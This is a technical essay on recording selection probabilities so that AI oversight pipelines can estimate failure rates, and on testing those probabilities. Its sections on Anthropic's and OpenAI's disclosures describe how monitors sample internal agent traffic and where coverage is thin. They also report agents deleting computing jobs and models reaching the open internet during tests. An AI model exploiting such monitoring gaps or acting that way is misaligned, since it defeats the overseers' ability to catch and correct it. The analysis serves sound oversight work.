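Researchers who train language models by reinforcement learning have compared recorded and recomputed probabilities directly. In this training, a model writes answers and receives a reward for each, and its weights are adjusted to make highly rewarded answers more likely. One program, the inference engine, produces the answers, and another, the training engine, updates the weights. The update uses the ratio of each token's new probability to its old one. The old probability, like p in the weighted estimates, is the chance of the choice the system made. Developers can record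 it when the inference engine produces the token or recompute it afterwards with the training engine.

The two engines can load identical weights and still compute different probabilities for the same token. *Rethinking Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) attributes this to differences in their low-level code, order of addition and numerical precision. The mismatch is worse in mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through only a few of their subnetworks, because a slight numerical difference can change which ones process the token.

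*Diagnosing Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning via a Zero-Mismatch Reference* (2026) measured the consequences. The researchers built an inference engine whose probabilities exactly match the training engine's, then trained Qwen3-1.7B, a small open model, on math problems in three ways.

| Inference engine | Old probability | Reward during training |
|---|---|---|
| Exact match | the same either way | stayed at about 0.93 |
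| Standard | recorded | fell to about 0.4 |
| Standard | recomputed | fell from 0.87 to 0.40 in 650 steps, partly recovered, then fell almost to zero after about 1,665 steps |

The two standard engines' probabilities were close on average, but for a few tokens one was about 2.7 times the other (a difference of nearly 1 in their logarithms). Recomputing the probabilities also hid this disagreement, because a common measure of how far a model has moved from its earlier version then used only the training engine's probabilities. That measure looked normal for the first 700 steps, while the reward was already falling.

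Recording the old probability only partly fixed the problem, because the training engine still computed the new probability with its own arithmetic. Some updates that looked like improvements in the training engine therefore didn't improve the inference engine's answers. Estimating the number of failures in an oversight log avoids this problem, since it divides by the recorded probability and needs no new one. Training also repeats its errors over thousands of steps, so the same numerical differences should do less harm in a single estimate, unless they move an output across a threshold.

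Li, Zhou and Lan (2026), in *On the Origin and Evolution of Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning*, say the inference engine should report probabilities from the distribution it actually sampled from, after any adjustments. It should also pass on the tokens themselves, because converting text back into tokens can produce a different sequence. For the same reason, a language-model detector's log could keep the exact tokens the detector received.

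Li, Zhou and Lan also separate errors due to arithmetic from errors due to outdated weights by running the training engine with the weights that the inference engine used. This is possible only if someone has kept those weights.

### Combining logs from several detectors

Old versions can also be useful for making estimates more precise. A log that covers a year may contain decisions based on many detectors. Weighting each output by its own recorded probability gives an unbiased total, but Agarwal, Basu and colleagues (2017), in *Effective Evaluation Using Logged Bandit Feedback from Multiple Loggers*, show that this can make poor use of the data. Their balanced estimator divides instead by the average probability across all the logging policies:

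p̄(a|x) = Σⱼ nⱼ · πⱼ(a|x) / n

Here πⱼ(a|x) is policy j's probability of choosing a in context x, nⱼ is the number of records from policy j, and n is the total number of records. In a small example with two policies, this reduced the variance from 64.27 to 12.43.

The formula requires every policy's probability for every recorded choice, including choices that another policy made. Agarwal, Basu and colleagues call this a "very mild assumption" because the operator designed the policies and can store their code. An operator that rents its detector from another company may not be able to store the detector's code.

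Suppose one detector was used in January and a new one in February, with equal numbers of outputs and the same mix in both months. The old detector gave a January output a score of 0.75, so its review probability was 0.2. The new detector would have given it a score of 0.65 and a probability of 0.001. The average of the two probabilities is 0.1005, so the output's weight is 1/0.1005, or about 10. Calculating this requires running the new detector on the January output, which is easy in February. For February outputs we have to run the old detector, so we need to keep it after replacing it.

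Only reviewed outputs need the extra scores, because the others add nothing to the estimated number of failures. In the example, that is about 3,000 outputs a day instead of a million. The operator can run both detectors on these outputs while both are available, then store the scores with their version IDs. The stored inputs have to include everything either detector reads. If the old detector read only the last reply and the new one reads the whole conversation, an operator who saved only the last reply couldn't run the new one on January's outputs.

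If the old detector is gone and nobody stored its scores, the operator can use the 2017 paper's weighted estimator. It needs only the probability recorded for each choice, and it gives more weight to logs that produce less noisy estimates. In the small example, its variance was 4.19, lower than the balanced estimator's. But in the paper's experiments, the balanced estimator did better when the policies were similar, as successive versions of a detector often are. The weighted estimator also requires each log to satisfy the support condition separately. If experts read only flagged outputs in January, the operator can't use that month's log in the weighted estimator to estimate the total number of failures.

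## The complete record and what AI pipelines record today

Take one of the three failures in the million-output example that the detector missed and an expert found. Suppose the detector gave this output a score of 0.62, below the threshold of 0.7, so the selection rule set its review probability to 0.001. Its random number was 0.00041, which is below 0.001, so it went to an expert. Its record needs at least these fields:

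| Field | Value | Question it helps answer |
|---|---|---|
| Output ID | 731426 | Which label belongs to this decision? |
| Time of decision | 10:14:07 | Which period does the output count towards? |
| Flag | no | Did the detector catch it? |
| Inclusion probability | 0.001, from a rule | How many outputs does it represent? |
| Result of the draw | review | Did chance select it? |
| Label | failure | Did the model fail? |

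A small team could reasonably start by recording these six fields for every selected output, along with a daily count of flagged and unflagged outputs. An analyst can use these records to reproduce the estimate of 9,000 failures and the detector's precision and recall, and can also calculate the standard error if the draws were independent.

The six fields are not enough to evaluate a new threshold or detector, or to find out why a number looks wrong. A fuller record adds these:

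| Field | Value | Question it helps answer |
|---|---|---|
| Score | 0.62 | How close did it come to a flag? |
| Threshold | 0.7, inclusive | Would a different threshold have caught it? |
| Detector version | hash of its files | Which detector produced the score? |
| Detector's input | hash of a stored copy | How would a new detector score the same text? |
| Selection rule version | rule 12 | Why was the probability 0.001? |
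| Stages and routes | flag review only, 0.001 | Which factor needs correcting if the product is wrong? |
| Random draw | 0.00041, with a label for the key | Did the software follow the rule? |
| Unit of the draw | this output alone | How precise is the estimate? |
| Final action | review, no override | Did anyone change the result of the draw? |
| Probability that the log kept the record | 1 | Does the record need a weight of its own? |
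| Label status and dates | finished on day 2 of 7 | Is a label late, or missing for good? |
| Reviewer and rubric version | reviewer 12, version 4 | Would someone else have judged it differently? |
| Reviewer saw the flag or score | no | Could the detector have influenced the label? |

The software should never edit the decision fields after writing them. It should record anything that happens later in a separate entry with the same ID, as the Decision Service does with rewards.

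Analysts need the selection probability, but the detector should never receive it as an input. Agarwal and colleagues have seen developers store probabilities with the context and accidentally turn them into features. A detector retrained on such records could learn that a probability of 0.2 means the old detector flagged the output, and it would then copy the old detector's mistakes.

### Outputs that nobody reviewed

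Experts read 2,990 outputs, which leaves 997,010 without a label. A daily count of the unlabeled outputs is enough to estimate the failure rate, but a short record of each one is still worth keeping. The record could hold the output's ID, time, score, detector version, rule version, selection probability and the result of the draw.

The earlier estimate for a threshold of 0.5 relied on knowing that 20,000 outputs had scored between 0.5 and 0.7. An analyst can count those outputs from the short records. Without these records, the analyst would have only the 20 outputs that experts reviewed and would have to estimate the number as 20/0.001, with a standard error of about 4,500. An investigator can also use the short records to look up a harmful output months later and check whether the detector scored it.

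If a short record takes about 100 bytes, a million records a day come to about 37 gigabytes a year. Storing the full texts, at perhaps 8,000 bytes each, would take nearly 3 terabytes a year. If even the short records take too much storage, an operator can keep hourly counts for each combination of score band, detector version and rule version, but nobody could trace individual outputs from those counts.

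### When someone overrides the choice

MSN's editors sometimes override the Decision Service by locking an article in place, for instance when news breaks. According to Agarwal and colleagues, typical systems record only the editors' choice. Suppose the service picks a sports story with probability 0.703 and the editors replace it with an earthquake report. Logging the earthquake report with 0.703 would give it the sports story's probability. The record should include the service's choice and its probability, the article that readers saw, and the reason for the difference.

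How to analyse such records depends on why the editors stepped in. If they lock the position for an hour regardless of what the service chooses, the analyst can drop that hour, and the estimate then covers the rest of the day. If they replace only the choices they dislike, dropping the replaced records biases the estimate. An article they replace half the time reaches readers half as often as its logged propensity implies, so its clicks would get only half the weight they should.

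In a review pipeline, people can override the draw by adding or removing outputs. Suppose a manager adds 50 outputs to the day's queue by hand and removes 30 that the draw had selected. The experts will label all 50, but only those the draw also selected belong in the weighted total. The 30 removed outputs are selected outputs with missing labels, but if the log stores only the final action, they look like outputs the draw never selected. If 18 of them were flagged failures, the estimate would fall by 90, and nobody could tell why from the log.

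### How long to wait for a label

Clicks on a news site can arrive seconds or hours after an article appears, and some types of article attract clicks faster than others. Agarwal and colleagues give the example of clickbait, whose quick clicks can temporarily bias a system in its favour. The Decision Service therefore holds each record for the same fixed period (ten minutes at MSN) before using it. If no reward has arrived by then, it records a default reward, such as 0.

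Experts may also label some outputs sooner than others. Suppose that after one day they have labelled 1,000 of the 2,000 flagged outputs in the queue. They began with the obvious cases, so 900 of the 1,000 are failures, and the detector's precision appears to be 90% instead of 60%. The operator can avoid this by waiting until seven days after each decision to use its label. The order in which experts label the outputs then doesn't matter, as long as they finish in time.

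A default of 0 is usually right for clicks, because a reader who hasn't clicked within ten minutes probably never will. But an output with no label after seven days may be a failure that nobody has read, so its status should be "unfinished" instead of 0. A random sample of the unfinished outputs should go back to the experts.

Experts sometimes correct a label, so the log should keep both versions with their dates. If an analyst compares January with June using the latest labels, January's labels have had five more months to be corrected. Using each label as it stood on day seven gives both months the same amount of time for corrections.

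### Who labelled it and what they could see

The million-output example assumes that every label is correct, but even a few labeling errors among unflagged outputs can change the estimate a lot. Suppose experts mistake 0.5% of harmless outputs for failures. They would mislabel about 5 of the 987 harmless outputs among the unflagged reviews. Each of these has a weight of 1,000, so the estimated total would rise from 9,000 to about 14,000.

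A second expert should therefore check every unflagged output that the first expert calls a failure, which is only about eight a day here. The second expert should also check a random sample of the outputs that the first one passed, since a missed failure is just as serious. The record should include both labels and identify both reviewers.

Reviewers work from a rubric, which defines what counts as a failure. If version 5 of the rubric counts partial instructions for making a weapon as a failure and version 4 didn't, the estimated failure rate will rise on the day of the change, even if the model behaves as before.

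A reviewer who can see the flag may defer to the detector. Suppose experts who see it wrongly label 80 of the 800 harmless flagged outputs as failures, and overlook one of the three unflagged failures. The detector's precision would appear to be 64% and its recall 76%, when the correct figures are 60% and 67%. The operator should hide the flag and mix flagged and unflagged outputs in one queue, because separate queues would reveal which outputs were flagged. If the reviewing software has to show the flag, the operator should record that reviewers could see it.

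### Privacy and deletion

The text is the largest part of the record and also the most sensitive. An early version of OpenTelemetry's *Semantic Conventions for GenAI operations* requires any software that can capture prompts and completions to offer a way to turn capture off, and gives privacy as one of three reasons.

If an operator has to delete an output's text after an expert has labelled it, they can keep the decision fields and the label, and the estimate of 9,000 failures will stay the same. But they can apply a new rubric, get a second opinion or score the output with a new detector only before deleting the text. Anthropic is moving towards keeping data for 30 days on its most capable models, according to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blog post about the company's latest safety report. With seven days for the first label, that would leave 23 for any further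 work.

The remaining fields can still identify someone. A user's name next to the label "asked for weapon instructions" is about as sensitive as the conversation itself. The operator can replace names and conversation IDs with random codes. These still show which outputs came from the same conversation, which may be needed to calculate the standard error. A hash of the text should use a secret key, because otherwise anyone who guesses a short message can hash the guess and see whether it matches.

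Some users will delete a conversation before an expert reads it. Suppose they delete 20 of the 990 unflagged outputs selected for review, and the experts find three failures among the other 970. Each output has a weight of 1,000 and any of the 20 could be a failure, so the estimate of missed failures could be anywhere from 3,000 to 23,000, before accounting for sampling error. People who misuse a model have more reason than most to delete their conversations, so it would be risky to assume that the 20 failed at the same rate as the rest. The log should at least keep an entry for each one, marked "deleted before review".

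### What Anthropic discloses

Anthropic and OpenAI appear to be the only developers that have described how they monitor their own staff's use of AI models. Anthropic published an account covering Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, and its *Risk Report* (2026), released in August, has an appendix on the same subject. The monitors are other Claude models. One kind reads only what the monitored model wrote, and the other also reads the prompt. The table combines the April account with ai.rud.is's summary of the August appendix. "Common scaffolds" are the programs employees most often use to let a model run commands and call other tools.

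| Internal traffic | Reads the prompt? | Monitor, April | Monitor, August | Share monitored |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outputs with written reasoning, common scaffolds | no | Opus 4.6 | Opus 4.6 | 100% |
| Outputs with written reasoning and signs of tool use | no | Opus 4.6 | Opus 4.6 | 5% |
| Tool calls that take actions, common scaffolds | yes | Opus 4.6 | Opus 4.8 | 25% |
| Other traffic with signs of tool use | yes | Opus 4.6 | Opus 4.8 | 0.2% |
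| Remaining traffic | yes | Opus 4.6 | Opus 4.8 | 0.02% |

This disclosure is unusually specific, so we can calculate weights from it. An exchange sampled at 0.2% represents 500 exchanges. In April, everything the first kind of monitor flagged also went to the second kind, so a tool call from a common scaffold reached the second with probability 1 if the first had flagged it and about 0.25 otherwise. The last row is less useful because ai.rud.is describes that sampling as "inconsistent".

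The sampling rates apply to single exchanges, and an agent's transcript may contain many. If the draws are independent, a transcript with 20 tool calls has a 99.7% chance of being sampled at least once at a 25% rate, but only a 3.9% chance at 0.2%. ai.rud.is reports that the cyber incidents that led Anthropic to raise its estimate of misalignment risk all occurred in traffic sampled at 0.2%.

These are the probabilities that a monitor reads an exchange, not that an expert does. A second stage discards 95% of the flags from the monitor that reads prompts. A summarising program then picks out the most concerning cases, and researchers read about 50 transcripts a week. The program's selection resembles a queue that takes the highest scores, so most outputs probably have no chance of a human label. Anthropic also changes the second-stage filters regularly without measuring the effect on recall.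 In two incidents, Mythos Preview deleted large numbers of computing jobs by mistake. The first stage flagged both incidents, but the second didn't pass them on. Measuring such losses would require a log of the stage at which each output left the pipeline and the version of the filter that removed it.

Anthropic built the pipeline to find dangerous actions rather than to count them, and a ranked queue suits that purpose. But no one can tell from the 50 transcripts a week how often Anthropic's internal agents misbehave.

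Anthropic also reports a detector change that affected the figures. The first version of the monitor that reads prompts gave its verdict directly and flagged 0.3% of internal traffic. A later version, which wrote out its reasoning before giving a verdict, flagged 1%, though the traffic may also have changed. In a plot of the flag rate that left out the monitor version, misconduct would appear to have tripled.

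Some of the human checking at Anthropic doesn't depend on a detector. Researchers spent tens of hours reading transcripts to check the models that had scored Mythos Preview in training and testing. They chose a "substantial minority" of the transcripts by random sampling, text searches or other methods that ignore the scores. They report not seeing many important failures that the scorers had missed, but they don't say how many of the transcripts were random. If 300 random transcripts contained no missed failures, we could be 95% confident that the rate of missed failures was below about 1%, whereas text searches that found nothing would give no such limit.

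### What OpenAI discloses

OpenAI's system card (a report that accompanies a new model) for GPT-5 includes Production Benchmarks, a set of safety tests the company had introduced with ChatGPT agent. OpenAI describes the conversations in the set as "representative of production data". In the later card for GPT-5.4 Thinking, it instead describes the tests as "challenging examples" built around cases its existing models handled badly, and says the error rates aren't representative of average traffic.

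The warning is welcome, because these error rates can't be reweighted to give a failure rate for ordinary use without the probability that each conversation entered the set. The selection can also distort comparisons between models. As an extreme case, suppose an old and a new model each fail in 1% of conversations, but mostly in different ones. In a test set made up only of the old model's failures, the old model would fail every time and the new one perhaps 20% of the time, although neither is safer.

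OpenAI has also reported that its monitor for internal use flagged every transcript that employees had independently flagged. Employees presumably notice the blatant cases, so this is like measuring recall on user reports, which have unknown selection probabilities. Also reviewing a random sample of the transcripts that neither flagged would give a real estimate of recall.

### Not disclosed and not recorded

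The absence of a threshold or probability from a public document doesn't show that the developer lacks it. Anthropic's April account gives no threshold for its monitors and doesn't specify whether each log entry includes the sampling rate, but the company may well have a threshold and log the rate. It keeps some of the pipeline's weaknesses out of the public version so that future models don't learn about them from search results or training data. This is a good reason to withhold a threshold from the public, but an auditor could still inspect it privately.

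Other gaps are permanent because nobody recorded the information. ai.rud.is describes an Anthropic employee whose AI use the company did not log or monitor. The employee gave an agent an open-ended task on a sensitive computing cluster. That agent started others, one of which deleted many jobs. Anthropic thinks the agent that deleted them meant to delete only its own jobs, but there is no monitoring record to confirm this.

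A larger case falls between the two. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026) reports that from May 2025 to April 2026, a software setting disabled the biological-weapons classifiers for about 50,000 outside contractors. The setting also disabled the logging of flags, so no record of the flags from that time exists. But Anthropic had kept the transcripts, and it later had Claude Sonnet 5 read every human message from the period. That produced 1,197 high-risk transcripts:

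| Source of the transcript | Flagged | Read by staff | Probability of being read |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's own teams | 757 | not reported | unknown |
| Deliberate tests by contractors | 378 | 30, at random | 0.08 |
| Other contractor work | 62 | 62 | 1 |

Staff found no clearly concerning misuse in the 92 transcripts they read. These included all of the 62 but only a random sample of 30 from the 378, so the 378 could still include up to about 35 cases of such misuse, at 95% confidence. Nothing in the account suggests that staff read any transcripts that Sonnet 5 hadn't flagged, so Sonnet 5's recall is unknown.

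A small random sample of the unflagged exchanges could have revealed a classifier that misses a common kind of request, but it couldn't have ruled out something as rare as a serious attempt to build a weapon. If staff had read 3,000 of them and found no misuse, the upper limit on the rate of misuse would be about 0.1%, which is still 133,000 of the 133 million exchanges.

The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts* describes another case in which kept transcripts helped. Anthropic searched about 481 million of them for incidents in which its models had reached the open internet during security tests. One incident from January came to light only in August. Its transcript had existed all along, but nobody had looked at it.

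Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* says that the company's monitoring has since expanded to cover "most other forms" of internal use of its most advanced models as agents. This is encouraging, but "most" doesn't give a selection probability, and an analyst would need to know which forms still have a probability of zero.

### OpenTelemetry's conventions for generative AI

A team building a new pipeline may prefer a standard log format to one of its own. OpenTelemetry, whose sampling fields appeared earlier, has been developing conventions for generative AI, with standard names for the model, the messages it received and the result of an evaluation. The evaluation fields include a numeric score and a label, such as "pass" or "fail", which can hold a detector's score and its flag. The threshold, the detector's version and the review probability seem to have no standard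 fields, so the team would have to add them.

The sampling threshold, th, encodes the probability that the tracing software kept a span. It therefore corresponds to the "probability that the log kept the record" in the fuller table, not to the review probability. If the software keeps a quarter of all spans and experts review a flagged output with probability 0.2, th should be c, which encodes 0.25, and 0.2 belongs in another field. The team can't put that field next to th, because OpenTelemetry reserves that part of the header for keys in its own specification and tells developers of other software to use a separate entry.

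The conventions are also unfinished. An April 2026 copy of OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans* has "Development" status, and the project has moved the fields to a separate repository. An operator who adopts the field names now should store the version of the conventions with each record.

### Article 12 of the EU AI Act

Article 12 of the European Union's AI Act requires high-risk AI systems, such as those that screen job applicants or assess credit, to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The logs must help people identify risks and monitor the systems in use, and the companies responsible must generally keep them for at least six months.

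The article specifies what the log must contain for only one kind of system, remote biometric identification, which includes face recognition in public places. The log must show when each use began and ended, which database the system searched, the input data that led to a match, and who verified the result. The last item resembles the reviewer field in the fuller table. But a log that meets only this minimum omits the faces that the system failed to match, so an auditor could not estimate recall from it, just as with a pipeline that reviews only flagged outputs.

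Article 12 doesn't mention selection probabilities. A company could comply by recording flags and reviews and still be unable to estimate a failure rate. The EU has also postponed the duty to December 2027 for the high-risk uses that the Act lists, and to August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as machinery. Many chatbots and coding agents won't count as high-risk.

### Research that depends on known probabilities

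Some researchers who work with AI systems already record selection probabilities because their methods need them. Social scientists often have a language model label thousands of documents and then analyse the labels as if they were correct. Egami, Hinck, Stewart and Wei showed in 2023 that this can produce badly biased results even when 80–90% of the labels are right, since the errors may be related to whatever the researcher is studying. Their remedy, design-based supervised learning, has experts label a sample of the documents with known probabilities. It then replaces each machine label Ŷ with

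Ỹᵢ = Ŷᵢ + (Rᵢ/πᵢ) · (Yᵢ − Ŷᵢ)

Here Y is the expert's label, R is 1 if an expert labelled the document and 0 if not, and π is the probability that an expert labels it. R/π averages 1 over the random draw, so the machine labels cancel and Y remains. The result is unbiased however poor the machine labels are, as long as π is correct and above zero and the machine label for a document doesn't depend on the expert's label for it.

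We can apply this to the million outputs by using the flag as the machine label. Counting every flag as a failure gives 10,000. Among the reviewed flagged outputs, 800 were harmless, so the correction subtracts 800 × 5 = 4,000. The three missed failures add 3 × 1,000 = 3,000. The total is 9,000, the same as before. The standard error is also almost the same, because nearly all of it comes from the failures that the detector missed, and the machine label doesn't help with those. The method reduces the error more when the machine labels are accurate for the kinds of outputs that are rarely reviewed. It also needs a machine label for every output, including the 997,010 that nobody reviewed.

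Chatbot Arena is a website where visitors compare answers from two unnamed language models and vote for the better one. As Chiang, Zheng and colleagues explained in 2024, the site favours pairs of models for which another vote would reduce the uncertainty most. To calculate the ranking, it weights each vote by 1/P, where P is the probability of choosing that pair.

A simple win rate shows why the weights matter. Suppose a model wins 80% of its votes against a weak opponent and 40% against a strong one, and the site chooses the weak opponent 90% of the time. Out of 1,000 votes, the model wins 720 + 40 = 760, or 76%. Weighting each vote by the inverse of the probability that its opponent was chosen (1/0.9 or 1/0.1) gives 800 + 400 = 1,200 wins out of 2,000, or 60%, the model's average against the two opponents. The weights matter less in Chatbot Arena's ranking because its formula already accounts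 for the strength of each opponent. They would make no difference on average if that formula were exactly right, but they keep the choice of pairs from affecting the ranking when the formula is wrong.

The project has also published some of its votes. A 2023 release of 33,000 conversations includes the names of the two models, the vote, the time and an anonymous voter ID, but not the probability that those models would be paired. Anyone who wants to reweight the votes has to estimate that probability from how often each pair appears.

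## Checking that recorded probabilities are right

A wrong probability doesn't cause an error message. Suppose a bug in the million-output pipeline loses 15% of the flagged outputs that the draw selects, while the log still records a review probability of 0.2. Experts then read 1,700 flagged outputs instead of 2,000 and find 1,020 failures instead of 1,200. Each failure counts as 5, so the estimate is 5,100 flagged failures instead of 6,000. The estimate will be about 15% too low every day until someone tests the probabilities.

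Li, Chen and colleagues (2014) found in *Counterfactual Estimation and Optimization of Click Metrics for Search Engines* that testing the recorded probabilities was one of the most critical steps in their work. They warn that errors in small probabilities do the most harm, because the estimate divides by them. Suppose each recorded probability is 0.0005 too high. For flagged outputs, with a true probability of 0.1995, the error lowers the estimate by 0.25%. For unflagged outputs, with a true probability of 0.0005, it halves the estimate of missed failures from 3,000 to 1,500.

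### Counting the reviews

The simplest test compares the number of reviews with the number that the recorded probabilities imply. For any group of outputs, if the draws are independent,

expected reviews = Σ pᵢ, with standard deviation √(Σ pᵢ(1 − pᵢ))

Both sums include every output in the group, even those nobody reviewed. For the 10,000 flagged outputs, the expected count is 2,000 reviews, with a standard deviation of 40. A count of 1,700 is 7.5 standard deviations below that, which would happen by chance less than once in a trillion days.

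Li and colleagues call this the arithmetic mean test. They suggest judging the gap with a general bound such as Hoeffding's inequality, which says that for n independent draws

Pr(gap ≥ t) ≤ 2 · exp(−2t²/n)

This works for the flagged outputs, where a gap of 300 has a probability of at most 3 in 100 million. But the bound ignores how small the probabilities are, so it is nearly useless for the unflagged outputs. With 990,000 draws, the gap would have to exceed 1,350 to be significant at the 5% level, but only 990 reviews are expected, so the reviews could stop altogether without setting off an alarm. Comparing the gap with that group's standard deviation, which is about 31, would reveal the problem at once.

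### Adding up the weights

A second test uses the weights. Each output has a chance pᵢ of adding 1/pᵢ to the total, so it adds 1 on average, and the weights of the reviewed outputs should add up to roughly the number of outputs:

Σ 1/pᵢ ≈ N, with standard deviation √(Σ (1 − pᵢ)/pᵢ)

The first sum covers only the reviewed outputs, and the second covers all outputs. In the example, the weights add up to 2,000/0.2 + 990/0.001 = 1,000,000, with a standard deviation of about 31,400.

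If experts review only 1,700 flagged outputs, the total falls to 998,500, which is well within the normal range because flagged outputs account for only 1% of the weight. We have to test them separately to detect the shortfall. Their weights add up to 8,500 instead of 10,000. With a standard deviation of 200, that is again a gap of 7.5 standard deviations.

The two tests always agree when every output in a group has the same recorded probability, but they can disagree when the probabilities vary. Suppose the selection rule gives half of 10,000 flagged outputs a probability of 0.3 and the other half 0.1. The log records these probabilities, but a bug makes the software apply 0.2 to every output. The expected number of reviews is 1,500 + 500 = 2,000, and experts do read about 2,000, so the count looks right. But the weights add up to about 1,000/0.3 + 1,000/0.1 = 13,333 instead of 10,000, which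 is 14 standard deviations too high.

The harmonic mean test, also from Li and colleagues, gives each reviewed output a value of 1/p and each unreviewed one a value of 1/(1 − p). The average should be 2, because

p · 1/p + (1 − p) · 1/(1 − p) = 2

The table applies all three tests to the 10,000 flagged outputs.

| Test | Expected | 15% of reviews lost | 0.2 applied instead of 0.3 and 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
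| Count | 2,000 | 1,700 | 2,000 |
| Sum of weights | 10,000 | 8,500 | 13,333 |
| Harmonic mean | 2 | 1.89 | 2.35 |

London and Joachims (2022), in *Control Variate Diagnostics for Detecting Problems in Logged Bandit Feedback*, point out that the harmonic mean test requires the probabilities of actions the system didn't take. They propose using the average weight instead:

(1/n) Σ π(aᵢ|xᵢ)/pᵢ ≈ 1

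This should hold for any policy π, as long as the logging policy has full support and the propensities are right. If π is "review everything", the quantity tested is the sum of weights divided by the number of outputs. An oversight team can therefore run the weight test with only the records of reviewed outputs and a daily count of the rest. The other two tests also need the short records of unreviewed outputs.

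Li and colleagues ran their tests on logs from a search engine's spelling corrector, which chose at random among possible corrections of a query. The tests revealed faults in early versions of the data collection. After the team fixed these faults, the tests showed no major problems in the final log of about 15 million searches.

### Mismatches in online experiments

Companies that run A/B tests check their records in much the same way. They look for a sample ratio mismatch, which occurs when the split of users between versions of a test differs from the intended split by more than chance would explain. SRM Checker's *Frequently Asked Questions* describes a test meant to divide 1,000 visitors equally that records 600 in one group and 400 in the other. The chance of a split at least that uneven is about 1 in 4 billion.

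The usual test is chi-square, which adds up (observed − expected)²/expected over the groups. If experts review 1,700 of the 10,000 flagged outputs, it gives

300²/2,000 + 300²/8,000 = 56.25

This is 7.5², so it's the count test in another form.

Mismatches are common. Microsoft's *Diagnosing Sample Ratio Mismatch in A/B Testing* reports them in about 6% of the company's A/B tests. At LinkedIn, they used to affect about 10% of the tests that analysed only users who met some condition. According to SRM Checker, both companies had already spent several years removing the causes. Splitting users between two versions is one of the simplest kinds of random selection, so an oversight pipeline with several stages could easily have more faults.

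Missing records are often the ones that matter most. When a team at MSN tested increasing an image carousel from 12 cards to 16, engagement appeared to fall, but the test had a sample ratio mismatch. Microsoft found that some users had engaged with the larger carousel so much that a filter misclassified them as bots and removed them. After the team corrected this, the result reversed. An oversight pipeline could have the same problem if it discarded repetitive requests as automated traffic, since someone trying to get around a model's safeguards may send the same request many times.

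#### When to raise an alarm

Microsoft raises an alarm only if the p-value, the probability of so large a gap arising by chance, is below 0.0005, which corresponds to about 3.5 standard deviations. For the flagged outputs, the alarm would go off if there were fewer than about 1,861 reviews or more than 2,139. For the unflagged outputs, the count would have to differ from 990 by about 110, or 11%, so one day's reviews can't reliably reveal a 5% error in the floor probability. With thirty days of data, the threshold falls to about 2%.

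Each daily check of the accumulating total is another chance of a false alarm. According to *Anytime-Valid Inference for Multinomial Count Data* (2020), the chi-square test's guaranteed false-alarm rate holds only if the analyst runs the test once, and continuous monitoring requires a sequential test, which allows for repeated looks at the data. *Ensure A/B Test Quality at Scale with Automated Randomization Validation* (2022) also uses a sequential test, and sets a minimum size for the differences it flags. Without that minimum, a test with millions of users will almost certainly flag differences as small as 0.1%, which are too small to matter.

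SRM Checker didn't support experiments that change their split as results come in, because summary counts aren't enough to work out the expected split. If the log records a probability for every decision, the analyst can work it out by adding up the probabilities, even if the rate changed every hour.

### Finding the fault

Recomputing the stored draws can show which records are wrong. Li and colleagues recommend this as an alternative to the statistical tests, which they say detect only some problems. If the pipeline lost 300 selected outputs, the count test shows only that roughly 300 reviews are missing. Recomputing the draws identifies every flagged output that had a draw below 0.2 but no review, so an investigator can see what they have in common.

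Replay can't detect a fault in the random numbers. Suppose a bug prevents any draw from falling below 0.05 but leaves the rest evenly spread. Only 0.15/0.95, or 15.8%, of the flagged outputs would then have a draw below 0.2. Every decision would match its draw, but experts would review about 1,580 outputs instead of 2,000. The operator also needs to count the reviews.

If the log records each stage, counting outputs at every stage helps locate a fault. *Addressing Hidden Imperfections in Online Experimentation* (2022) recommends this for A/B tests, with a separate check at each step from assigning users to showing them the change. In the review pipeline, suppose the draw selects 2,010 flagged outputs, 2,005 reach the queue, and experts label 1,700. The draw is working, and the fault is in the review stage, where 305 outputs went unlabeled.

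Analysts also have to group outputs by facts fixed before the draw. Suppose the detector tags 1,000 flagged outputs as being about biology, and experts review 200 of them. While reading other flagged outputs, the experts change the tags of 100 more to biology. Anyone who groups the outputs by their latest tags will find 300 reviews among 1,100 biology outputs, when the expected number is 220. The excess arises because experts can correct only the tags of outputs they read, though it looks like a serious fault in the draw. Microsoft describes the same mistake in a test that adds a coupon field to a checkout page, where analysing only the users who saw the field would exclude everyone with the old page.

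If nobody can recover the missing reviews, the analyst can still calculate a range for the number of flagged failures, as with the deleted conversations. SRM Checker describes the same method for A/B tests. With 300 flagged reviews missing, the number is 1,020 × 5 = 5,100 if none of the 300 outputs were failures and 1,320 × 5 = 6,600 if all were. That range is narrow enough to be useful because each missing review has a weight of only 5.

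### The Criteo propensities

Lefortier and colleagues checked the propensities in the Criteo advertising log before publishing it. The log covers more than 103 million banner ads, each showing between one and six products. Criteo's system gave every candidate product a score and drew products one at a time, with probabilities proportional to their scores. Multiplying the probabilities of a banner's draws gives its propensity.

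The arithmetic and harmonic mean tests require the same set of possible actions every time, but Criteo's candidates varied from ad to ad, so the researchers used the average weight instead. Because the log kept only a tenth of the ads that nobody clicked, they also had to adjust for the missing ones.

The result depends on the policy π being tested. If π is the logging policy, every weight is p/p = 1, so the average is exactly 1 even if the propensities are wrong. Lefortier and colleagues therefore tested policies increasingly different from Criteo's, ending with one that chose products uniformly at random. The table shows the results for the uniform policy.

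| Products in the banner | Average of 1/p | Average weight, with 99% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12 | 0.982 ± 0.012 |
| 2 | 329 | 0.931 ± 0.048 |
| 3 | 18,700 | 0.860 ± 0.090 |
| 4 | 2.3 million | 0.877 ± 0.389 |
| 5 | 26 million | 0.373 ± 0.115 |
| 6 | 3.5 billion | 0.506 ± 0.066 |

The average should be 1 but is lower in every row, and only the interval for banners with four products includes 1. Lefortier and colleagues treat this as a problem of high variance rather than wrong propensities. They warn that the intervals are unreliable when the weights vary so much, and they limited their benchmark to banners with one product.

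The average tends to be too low because rare events carry huge weights. As with the review floor of 0.0001 in the earlier example, most samples contain none of the rarest cases and give too low a figure, while a few contain one and give a figure far too high. The least likely six-product banner in the log had a propensity of about 1 in 2.3 quadrillion, so even 14 million banners of that size may include too few of the rare ones.

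A low average weight can therefore mean either that the recorded probabilities are wrong or that some are too small for the amount of data, and the check alone doesn't show which. This gives an oversight team another reason to avoid a very low probability floor, which makes the probabilities hard to test as well as making the estimates noisy.

### Errors that cancel

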